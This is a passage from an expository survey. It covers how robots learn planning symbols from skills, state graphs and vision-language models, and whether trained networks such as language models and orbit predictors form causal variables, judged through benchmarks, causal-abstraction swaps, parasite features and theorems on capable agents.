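| Skill | Precondition set | Effect set | Leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the door | x from 0 to 10 | x from 7.8 to 8.2 | θ |
| Open the door | x from 7.5 to 8.5, θ from 0 to 5 | θ from 85 to 90 | x |

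The robot starts somewhere between 1 and 3 metres, with θ between 0 and 1. We can check the plan "walk, then open" as follows:

1. Every starting state is in the precondition set for walking.
2. After walking, x is between 7.8 and 8.2, and θ is still between 0 and 1.
3. All these states are in the precondition set for opening, so the plan will work.
4. After opening, x is still between 7.8 and 8.2, and θ is between 85 and 90.

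Let AtDoor mean that x is between 7.8 and 8.2, Shut that θ is between 0 and 1, and Ajar that θ is between 85 and 90. Walking adds AtDoor. Opening requires AtDoor and Shut, deletes Shut and adds Ajar. A planner can use these names without the numbers. There is no symbol for being halfway down the corridor, because neither skill depends on it.

If the robot walked less accurately and stopped anywhere between 7.3 and 8.7 metres, some of its stopping points would be outside the precondition set for opening, so the plan might fail. Konidaris and colleagues handle such cases by replacing sets with probability distributions. If every stopping point in that range is equally likely, the probability that the robot can open the door is 1.0/1.4, or about 71%.

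Different skills would lead to different symbols in the same building. A robot that drives to the middle of a wall needs symbols such as "at the left wall", but one that follows the walls until it reaches a corner needs symbols for the corners.

### A robot, a bottle and a cupboard

Konidaris and colleagues tested their method on a wheeled robot with two arms, in a room with a cupboard, a cooler and a bottle. A switch controlled a light inside the cupboard, and the light was so bright that the robot couldn't detect anything in there while it was on. The researchers programmed ten skills: going to the cupboard or the cooler, opening and closing each of them, turning the switch on and off, and picking up and putting down the bottle. They did not program how the skills affected one another. For example, the robot needed both hands free to open the cupboard, and the open door blocked the switch.

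The robot recorded depth images, its location and its joint angles before and after each of 167 skill executions. The researchers chose the executions by hand to cover the possibilities evenly. The software compressed each state into 30 numbers and learned 12 operators. There were more operators than skills because picking up and putting down each needed one operator for the cooler and another for the cupboard. The symbols had names such as "symbol5", and the researchers had to draw the states that symbol5 covered to see that it meant "the cupboard is open".

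To move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard, the robot opened the cooler but left the bottle inside. It went to the cupboard, turned off the light and opened the door, then went back for the bottle. The planner found this plan in 5 milliseconds. The test covered only two planning problems in one carefully arranged room, but the robot had to prepare several steps ahead, using dependencies that nobody had written down for it.

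A sceptic could say that the programmers had already built the symbols into the skills, because anyone who writes a program for opening a cupboard has decided that it matters whether the cupboard is open. The researchers had also stuck printed tags near the handles so that the skills could find the handles, although the symbol-learning software did not use the tags. Konidaris and colleagues accept that their method depends on suitable skills, and suggest that a robot could learn those too. In this experiment, the robot worked out which conditions each skill depends on.

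The symbols also do not transfer easily between tasks. *Learning Portable Representations* describes this as a major shortcoming, because each symbol's grounding is specific to the current task. For example, "at the cupboard" is a set of positions on one map, so the symbol can't be used in another room.

### Learning in a language with a known meaning

*Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan* (Geffner, 2022) starts with a language instead of a set of skills. Many researchers hope that the right inductive bias will lead a neural network to reusable concepts, but Geffner complains that they often leave the idea vague. He proposes choosing a formal language whose meaning we already understand and having a program search that language for a description that fits the data.

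This separates the language from what people write in it. The language of STRIPS has objects, relations and rules for actions, but blocks and packages are not part of it. In Geffner's view, symbolic AI was weak because people had to write the descriptions, which a program could learn instead. The meaning of the language then explains why the learned descriptions generalise. A rule that an agent can pick up any package in the same cell applies to a thousand packages as well as to two, because its variable can stand for any package. We would have to test an ordinary neural network on a thousand packages to find out whether it could handle them.

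Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Language-Based Causal Representation Learning*, illustrate this with an agent that carries two packages around a row of three cells. The learner receives only a graph, in which each node is a state with no visible contents and each arrow is an action leading from one state to another. The graph has 45 nodes, of which 27 (3 × 3 × 3) cover the positions of the agent and both packages when the agent's hand is empty, and 18 (2 × 3 × 3) cover the states in which it holds one of the packages. The 96 arrows are labeled Move, Pick or Drop.

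The learner searches for the simplest set of predicates and action rules that would generate exactly this graph. It measures simplicity by the number of rules and predicates and by how many arguments each one takes. It found three action rules and five predicates, which Bonet and Geffner could then interpret:

| Learned predicate | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| p₁ | The agent's hand is empty |
| p₂(x) | The agent is in cell x |
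| p₃(k) | The agent holds package k |
| p₄(k, x) | Package k is in cell x |
| p₅(x, y) | Cells x and y are next to each other |

The preference for simplicity largely determines which symbols the program chooses. A single rule covers all 60 arrows that are moves if the states record where the agent is and the program knows which cells are adjacent, whereas giving every node its own symbol would mean describing all 96 arrows separately. The learned rules work for grids of any size and any number of packages.

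The graph must contain enough variety, however. When it had only one package, the learner found a predicate for "the package is in cell x", which is no use when there are two packages. When it had only two cells, the learner did not learn adjacency, because adjacency was not needed. The simplest predicates also may not be the ones a person would choose. From a graph of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three disks, a similar learner found one predicate that means "this disk is on that object" when its two arguments differ and "nothing is on this object" when they are the same. The rules it learned are still correct for any number of disks.

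The method also requires someone to tell when two observations show the same state, which is much of the difficulty when the observations are camera images. Bonet and Geffner mention later versions that handle noisy or incomplete records, and one that connects the predicates to pictures of objects on a grid.

### Predicates proposed by vision-language models

Other researchers get candidate predicates from vision-language models, which are trained on large numbers of images and texts. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Pix2pred that learns from a few demonstrations. In one task, people gave it six short demonstrations of wiping a table and throwing something away. The vision-language model proposed predicates such as NoObjectsOnTop(table) and judged from the images when each was true. Pix2pred then kept a small set that made planning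 efficient.

Afterwards, a Spot robot had to wipe a table in a different room and put the eraser away. The eraser was in a bin, so the robot had to empty the bin first. No demonstration had combined these steps. In three simulated environments, Pix2pred had the highest success rates of the methods tested on new problems with more objects and longer plans.

Pix2pred needs some initial predicates to state its goals. Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWrapper*, start with none. Their system uses OpenAI's GPT-5 and works as follows:

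1. GPT-5 suggests sequences of skills. The system favours those likely to produce a mixture of successes and failures, and those that combine skills in ways it has rarely tried.
2. The robot tries a sequence and records images before and after each skill.
3. If the current operators predict that two attempts at a skill should both succeed, but one failed, the system asks GPT-5 for a predicate that distinguishes them. It does the same if its symbols describe a success and a failure as having the same effect.
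4. The system works out new operators using the proposed predicate, and keeps the predicate only if they account for enough of all the attempts so far.

For example, the robot might manage to stack one object on another but fail when the lower object already has something on it. That would suggest a predicate for having a clear top.

The researchers tested SkillWrapper in a simulated kitchen with six objects and five skills. They used 20 easy problems that took up to 7 steps, 20 hard ones that took up to 15, and 10 impossible ones that the planner was supposed to identify. The percentages below are averages over five runs.

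| Method | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators written by an expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| Simulator's built-in predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper, choosing among GPT-5's sequences at random | 76% | 24% | 80% |
| ViLa, in which a model chooses each action directly | 46% | 14% | 20% |
| Model invents predicates from all the images, without the tests | 23% | 2% | 63% |
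| SkillWrapper with random skills | 4% | 0% | 100% |

SkillWrapper did much better than the version that invented predicates without the tests, so the model's general knowledge cannot explain its results. The untested version kept adding unnecessary predicates, which made its operators too restrictive. But SkillWrapper was well behind the expert on the hard problems, even though the planner was allowed several attempts at each. The random-skills system scored perfectly on the impossible problems because it had learned so little that it labeled nearly every problem impossible.

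The simulator's built-in predicates could describe every state in the kitchen, but none directly expressed that an object had nothing on top of it, so the planner tried to take objects from the bottom of a stack. This supports Konidaris and colleagues' argument, because a vocabulary can describe the world completely and still leave out a condition that a skill depends on.

On a real robot arm, SkillWrapper solved about 77% of problems in the settings where it had learned, compared with 67% for the expert's operators. With five problems and three runs, that difference is too small to mean much. Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5, which has to determine from an image whether each predicate is true, may do so more reliably for its own predicates than for a person's.

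### Skills, languages and pretrained concepts

All these methods learn some symbols, but each starts with something different.

| Method | Supplied | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Skills to symbols | Skills, a choice of which executions to record | Symbols and operators |
| State graphs | The graph, action labels, a planning language | Objects, predicates and action rules |
| Pix2pred | Skills, demonstrations, goal predicates, object descriptions, a pretrained model | Which further predicates to use, operators |
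| SkillWrapper | Skills, types of object, whether each attempt succeeded, a pretrained model | Which predicates to use, operators |

*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) lists what pretrained models can contribute to robot planning: prior knowledge of meanings, reusable skills and simplified descriptions of scenes. Nobody wrote NoObjectsOnTop for Pix2pred, but the pretrained model had learned from people who already talked about objects, tables and things being on top of one another. The robot's experience determined which of these concepts were useful. "Symbol5" depends much less on human language, which also makes it harder for a person to use when stating a goal.

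### Causes the agent cannot manipulate

A learned operator is a causal claim, because it predicts what will happen if the agent runs a skill. Geffner notes that planning languages describe how interventions change states, much as structural causal models describe how interventions change probability distributions. However, an operator covers only interventions the agent can make with its own skills.

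In the bottle experiment, this leaves the robot with no symbol for the light, although its operators for reaching into the cupboard require the switch to be off. The omission makes no difference as long as the switch controls the light. If somebody removed the bulb, the robot could pick up the bottle with the switch on, but its operators would still predict that it could not.

The robot also had no symbol for the bottle being in the cupboard. In the experiment, the bottle was always in the cooler, the cupboard or the robot's hand, so "not in the cooler and not in the hand" was enough to identify when it was in the cupboard. If a visitor took the bottle home, the robot would plan to fetch it from an empty cupboard. The researchers had built in the assumption that nothing changes in a place while the robot is elsewhere, and their framework did not yet support reasoning about hidden variables.

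Some errors are easier to correct. One operator included a 4% chance that driving to the cupboard would flip the switch, because the software had compressed one observation incorrectly. More trials would lower that estimate, but no number of trials would let the software distinguish the switch from the light if the two always changed together.

In *ExoPredicator*, Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) model changes that continue without the agent. They point out that recent systems assumed the world changes only through the agent's direct, instantaneous actions. Such a system cannot represent a kettle that boils some time after the robot switches it on. ExoPredicator also learns outside processes, each with a condition that starts it, a condition that must continue to hold, an effect, and a probability distribution for the delay before the effect. In one example, the robot's first plan spills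 water because its model doesn't include a jug filling up under a running tap. The robot learns this process from the spill, and its next plan succeeds.

A language model proposes the processes and predicates, and a statistical score balances how well they fit the data against how complicated they are. The system outperformed several baselines in five simulated tabletop environments. Its designers supplied the skills, a few basic predicates, models of the robot's own actions, and one or two demonstrations.

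The robot can check what the tap does by turning it on and off. It can't do this with a process that it can't start or stop, so it might mistake a sign for a cause, as with the umbrellas and the rain. To rule that out, it would need the same kinds of extra assumptions or varied conditions as a learner that only observes.

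## Whether large trained models have formed causal concepts

If we ask a language model whether a town would be colder 1,000 metres further up a mountain, it will say yes. People draw very different conclusions from answers like this:

- The model answers causal questions correctly.
- It contains an internal variable for altitude that plays the right causal role, so that changing the variable changes what the model says about temperature.
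- It formed that variable without receiving it from human text.

The answer about the town is evidence for the first claim, but hardly for the others. The model might be repeating an encyclopedia. Even if it does have a variable for altitude, people already had the concept and had written about it at length.

### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argued that language models are not causal even when they answer causal questions correctly. They started from a theorem that observational data cannot determine what an intervention would do without added causal assumptions. They noted that text can supply these assumptions by stating them. A table of altitudes and temperatures shows only that the two go together, whereas Wikipedia contains the statement that higher places are colder. A model can pick up the causal fact from that sentence by learning which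 words follow which.

One example from Zečević and colleagues is a published correlation of 0.79 between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per capita. A language model may have read that rich countries have more of both, and it can repeat this explanation without analysing any figures. Text also contains false causal statements, which would explain why models are sometimes wrong. Zečević and colleagues offered this account as a conjecture and reported that tests of the models of the time favoured it.

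The paper defines a model as causal with respect to a question if it can supply the right fact about an intervention, wherever the fact came from. Its objection is therefore mainly to how the model got its answers. The paper suggests that learning from physical measurements is what we mean by understanding and that reading an article is not. This standard seems too strict, since few people have measured the temperature at different altitudes themselves. The more useful part of the objection is its prediction that a model will fail on questions about variables nobody has written about if it only repeats causal statements.

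### Benchmarks for causal questions

CLadder (2023) is one of two early benchmarks that tested something close to this. A program generated its roughly 10,000 yes-or-no questions from causal graphs and probabilities, and some questions use invented words in place of familiar variables. GPT-4 answered about 62% correctly with a plain prompt and about 70% with a prompt that led it through the steps. Guessing would give about 50%.

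Corr2Cause, from the same period, describes which variables are correlated and asks what follows about their causes. For example, if A and B are each correlated with C but independent of each other, and no other variables are involved, then A and B must both be causes of C, barring exact coincidences. Seventeen language models did little better than chance on such problems. Further training raised some models' scores, but the scores fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions, so the models had learned something about the wording.

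These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The models were several generations older than Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and a model that can prove hard theorems in Lean can probably work out a graph with three variables.

Newer benchmarks try to make it harder to succeed by association. *CausalFlip* (2026) argues that models can often score well on traditional reasoning tests by exploiting links between the meanings of words. It uses three causal patterns, which we can illustrate with stress, poor sleep and headaches:

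| Pattern | Example | Does stress cause headaches? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Stress causes poor sleep, which causes headaches | Yes |
| Confounder | Poor sleep causes both stress and headaches | No |
| Collider | Stress and headaches both cause poor sleep | No |

The words are the same in each case, so a model that relies on the usual association between stress and headaches will get two of the three wrong. *NoisyCausal* (2026) generates a clean question from a known graph, then adds controlled disturbances, including irrelevant variables that could mislead a model relying on correlations. *ACED-Bench* (2026) tests how AI agents gather causal evidence and act on it.

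A high score on questions like these would be good evidence against the idea that models only recite. But a question about whether "zup" causes "wib" tests reasoning about variables that someone else has picked out, even if nobody has used those words before.

### Swapping internal states between two inputs

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it contains a particular variable. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, recommend asking whether a simple internal mechanism explains an ability and whether intervening on that mechanism changes the behaviour. They note that researchers have not tested most of the 137 abilities in one well-known catalogue in this way.

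The usual method treats the network as a detailed causal model and asks whether a simpler one is a faithful summary of it, in the sense of causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares this with studying the weather or an economy, where a great many small variables interact and we want a description with fewer. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, use the example of adding two-digit numbers. The simple model has a variable for the carry, which is 1 if the last digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. The test goes as follows:

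1. Run the network on 27 + 64 and record its internal state at some layer. The carry should be 1, and the answer is 91.
2. Run it on 18 + 11 and record the state at the same layer. Here the carry should be 0.
3. Go back to 27 + 64. Replace the part of the state that supposedly holds the carry with the same part from 18 + 11, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the result with the simple model. With the carry set to 0, the tens digit is 2 + 6 = 8, so the answer should be 81.

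Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's answer matches the simple model's.

The difficult step is finding the part of the state that holds the variable, because that part is rarely a single unit. *Distributed alignment search* uses training to find a suitable direction. Suppose the state at some layer is two numbers, and the later layers respond only to their sum. The first input gives (3, 1) and the second gives (0, 2). Swapping either number alone would mix the variable with other information, so we describe each state by its sum and difference, which are 4 and 2 for the first input and 2 and −2 for the second. We then give the first state the second one's sum, keep its own difference, and convert back to get (2, 0). A layer in a real network may have thousands of units, so a program searches for a rotation that makes the swaps work.

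*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a success for this method. Atticus Geiger and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, either "same" or "different". A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. The researchers found no separate groups of units for the two comparisons, but after a rotation, swaps affected the network's output much as they would if it were running the algorithm. Nobody had programmed the comparisons into the network, though the researchers had to think of the algorithm before they could test for it.

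### Mappings flexible enough to fit any network

A rotation is a simple kind of mapping between a network's state and the variables of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions:

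- It is possible to list the inputs, as it is for text or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit into the order of the network's layers.

The mapping can act as a huge lookup table. Since every input puts the network in a distinct state, the mapping can identify the input, compute the carry itself, and present the result as if it were a variable in the network. After a swap, it can look up a state that happens to lead to the required answer. The mapping has then done the arithmetic, so the successful swaps are no evidence of how the network adds.

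In experiments, flexible mappings fitted even networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete a story in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and "Kristi gave it to" somebody. The proposed variable recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person mentioned. With a sufficiently flexible mapping, swaps on untrained language models with random weights gave the predicted answer every time. The theorem does not cover these models, because it assumes that the network can do the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only after a model was fully trained, and their success roughly followed the model's progress.

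The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar worry long before. They argued that on a loose enough definition of implementation, a rock or a wall implements almost any program, because we can always match its physical states with the program's states. Many philosophers replied that a real implementation must also have the right causes and effects. The new theorem is harder to answer because the swaps already test causes and effects.

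*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem but argues that it matters less than it seems. If a mapping gives us full control over a network in an algorithm's terms, the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But we usually want an explanation that also predicts what the network will do in new cases. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If the child uses the general algorithm, we would expect the child to succeed when the faces are replaced with arrows pointing up or down. A lookup table built from shapes and faces would give us no basis for predicting how the child would do with arrows.

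This reply fits one of Sutter, Minder and colleagues' own results, in which a flexible mapping had low accuracy on names not used to fit it. Internal variables found with linear mappings have met the same standard. In a study the reply cites, they helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

### Links between unrelated features

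Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed that the mapping can mislead us even when it is restricted to linear functions. They considered a false rule of English, that "woman" takes a plural verb ("the woman next to the counter are"). A competent language model does not follow this rule, so no variable inside it should implement the rule.

Suppose, though, that part of the model's state is two numbers. The first is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and no later part of the network uses it. The second controls the verb, which is plural if the number is above 0. Both "man" and "woman" are singular, so the second number is −0.5 for each. We now swap the sum of the two numbers, as before:

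| State | First number | Second number | Sum | Difference | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man …" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| "The woman …" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | is |
| "The man …" with the sum from "The woman …" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | are |

The swap makes the verb plural by creating a connection between two numbers that the model itself never connects, so the verb only appears to depend on the subject's gender. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*, and they found one for this false rule in a real language model, Pythia-1b.

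They also found one for the carry, which is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed that variable. Swaps in Llama 3.1 8B changed the tens digit as the simple model predicts. But when the researchers deleted the two directions their mapping had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting random directions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the two directions were not the model's own carry, even though they could control the answer. It is not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

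A map of the model's states gave a further sign that the genuine rule, that plural subjects take plural verbs, differs from the parasite features. Sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region where the model produces a plural verb, whereas the direction that separated the inputs for the parasite features was at right angles to the direction that changed the output.

So a successful swap is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses a variable. The case is much stronger if removing the variable also damages the ability and the same mapping works on new kinds of input. The abstract roles in Llama, described earlier, meet the first of these conditions, since disabling the relevant attention heads made the model fail.

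### A network that predicts orbits

Language models are trained on text about forces and causes, so it is hard to tell what they would have learned without it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, avoided this problem by training a network only on the positions of planets. Their question came from the history of astronomy, in which Kepler could predict a planet's position by fitting an ellipse, and Newton later explained the ellipse by a force that also applies to falling apples and tides.

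Researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from guessing that each planet stays where it is.

They then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's mechanics. If it had, it should be able to learn the force on a planet from a few examples, because the force follows from quantities it would already represent. They gave it the correct forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system and trained it to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. They repeated the test on a larger set of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's predictions. The correct formula is

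$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. A simple learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the same program to the correct law every time.

A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network may have had no chance of learning it. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this problem by giving the network two correct forces from each new orbit when they searched for a formula, which would be enough to work out the missing constant. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, so that each mass affected the motion, and again found a nonsensical law.

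A smaller experiment used three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, along with ten correct force values that the prompt called only "outcomes". Most of their force predictions for the other positions were poor. These models could recite Newton's law, but knowing it from text did not ensure that they would recognise an unlabelled case of it. Current models may well do better.

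An experiment with the board game Othello suggests what such networks learn instead. The researchers took a network trained to predict moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The boards it produced were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of legal next moves. The network tended to treat positions as alike if they allowed the same moves.

### Getting from Kepler to Newton

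*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own token. The tokens did not indicate which intervals were adjacent, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. It therefore lacked the accurate distances it needed to compute a force that depends on distance.

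Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. They then checked how well they could read various quantities from its internal state with a linear formula, where a score of 1 is perfect:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
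|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long history, the network did what Kepler did, fitting an ellipse and continuing along it. With only two positions, it computed the force. We can see why from an approximate formula for the next position:

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

Here **r** is the planet's position, **a** is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force on it, and Δt is the time between observations. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The network has to add the acceleration to predict the curve, because it has too few points to fit an ellipse instead.

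The network that fitted ellipses predicted better because it used many positions, which averages out the noise. But if a passing star knocked a planet off course, the old ellipse would no longer predict its path, while the force law would still apply from the planet's new position. A representation of the force is therefore more useful for reasoning about interventions, and training on ordinary prediction did not favor it.

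This is a fairly good example of a network forming a causal variable without human text. Nobody gave it the concept of force or any examples of forces. But the researchers supplied coordinates centred on the Sun, and they chose a history of two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more. They also tested only whether the force could be read from the network's state, not whether changing the force encoded there would change the predicted orbit in the right way.

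### Theorems about what capable agents must have learned

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind took a more general approach in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). They asked what any sufficiently capable agent must have learned, whatever is inside it. They described an environment by a causal graph that includes a decision and a payoff. Somebody changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value, and the agent knows about the change and has to decide what to do.

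By their theorem, if the agent decides optimally under a large enough range of such changes, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the payoff. If it decides almost optimally, its decisions determine the graph and probabilities approximately. The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect those variables, as carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather, and that no single decision is always best. It also excludes rare environments in which the numbers coincide exactly.

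Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly predicting whether there will be a storm. Low air pressure causes storms and also moves the needle of a barometer. If somebody lowers the pressure, the chance of a storm is 0.8. To find this number from the agent's choices, we can also have somebody prevent the storm with probability 1 − q. The chance of a storm is then 0.8q, so an optimal agent starts predicting storms when q rises above 0.625, where that chance passes 0.5. If we see the agent switch there, we can calculate the original chance as 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If somebody pushes the needle down instead, the chance of a storm stays at its usual level, say 0.2, and the agent never predicts one. We can therefore tell from its choices that storms are caused by pressure and not by the needle.

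The proof takes the variables as given. Pressure, needle and storm are in the graph from the start, and the theorem recovers only the arrows and probabilities connecting them. The list of variables also determines which changes the agent must handle. As the fertiliser example showed, an action that is simple in one vocabulary can look contrived in another. The theorem therefore does not show that a capable agent would arrive at our variables rather than some translation of them.

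In 2025 Richens, Everitt and two colleagues proved a related result for agents that pursue goals with several steps. They assumed that the agent can see the full state of its environment and that the number of possible states is finite. If the agent achieves a wide enough range of goals almost as reliably as possible, its choices can be used to estimate the probability that each action leads from one state to another. These estimates become more accurate as the agent becomes more reliable and can handle longer goals.

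For example, suppose that pressing a faulty switch turns on a light 70% of the time. The agent's goal is to press the switch ten times and have the light come on either at most r times or more than r times, and its first move commits it to one of these outcomes. A good agent chooses "more than r" when r is 6, which succeeds 65% of the time, and "at most r" when r is 7, which succeeds 62% of the time. We can infer from the change in its choice between 6 and 7 that the probability is about 0.7. The result does not apply to agents whose goals cover only their next step.

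This proof also takes its basic vocabulary of states and actions as given. It assumes even less structure than the earlier theorem, because a state need not be broken into parts. An agent might know how likely each action is to lead from state 17 to state 42 without having any concept of a switch or a light.

Both theorems concern information that an observer could extract from an agent's choices. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* says that results of this kind do not show how the agent represents anything. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a similar point about causal abstraction, that two models can match under every intervention without our knowing which part of the detailed model corresponds to each variable in the simpler one. The theorems also do not show that any existing language model has a causal model of the world. Someone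 would first have to show that the language model makes nearly optimal decisions under all the required changes. The orbit network is not a counterexample, because it only predicted positions and never had to handle an intervention.

### Testing for concepts that people have not named

People who oversee a model need to predict what it will do in untested situations. Berti and colleagues think it is important to understand how new abilities arise, partly because some, such as manipulation, are harmful. An internal variable with a stable causal role could help people predict a model's behavior, but existing tests mostly check for variables that people already have in mind. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst must specify a model of the world before testing whether a network has learned it, and Liu and colleagues say much the same about reading quantities from a network's internal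 state.

The orbit networks show how this could mislead someone. The network that fitted ellipses scored about 0.9 when the researchers tested it for force. An analyst who had never thought of ellipses might have concluded that it represented force slightly inaccurately and expected it to make fairly good predictions for a planet knocked off course. The researchers avoided this mistake because they also tested for ellipses and found a much higher score, but they knew to run that test only because Kepler had proposed elliptical orbits four centuries earlier.

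Liu and colleagues suggest adding a second program that searches a network's internal state for simple relationships and writes them out as laws. Such a program might find a variable that nobody had thought to test for. The formula search in the orbit study was a step toward this, but the researchers had supplied the variables it started with, two masses and a distance.
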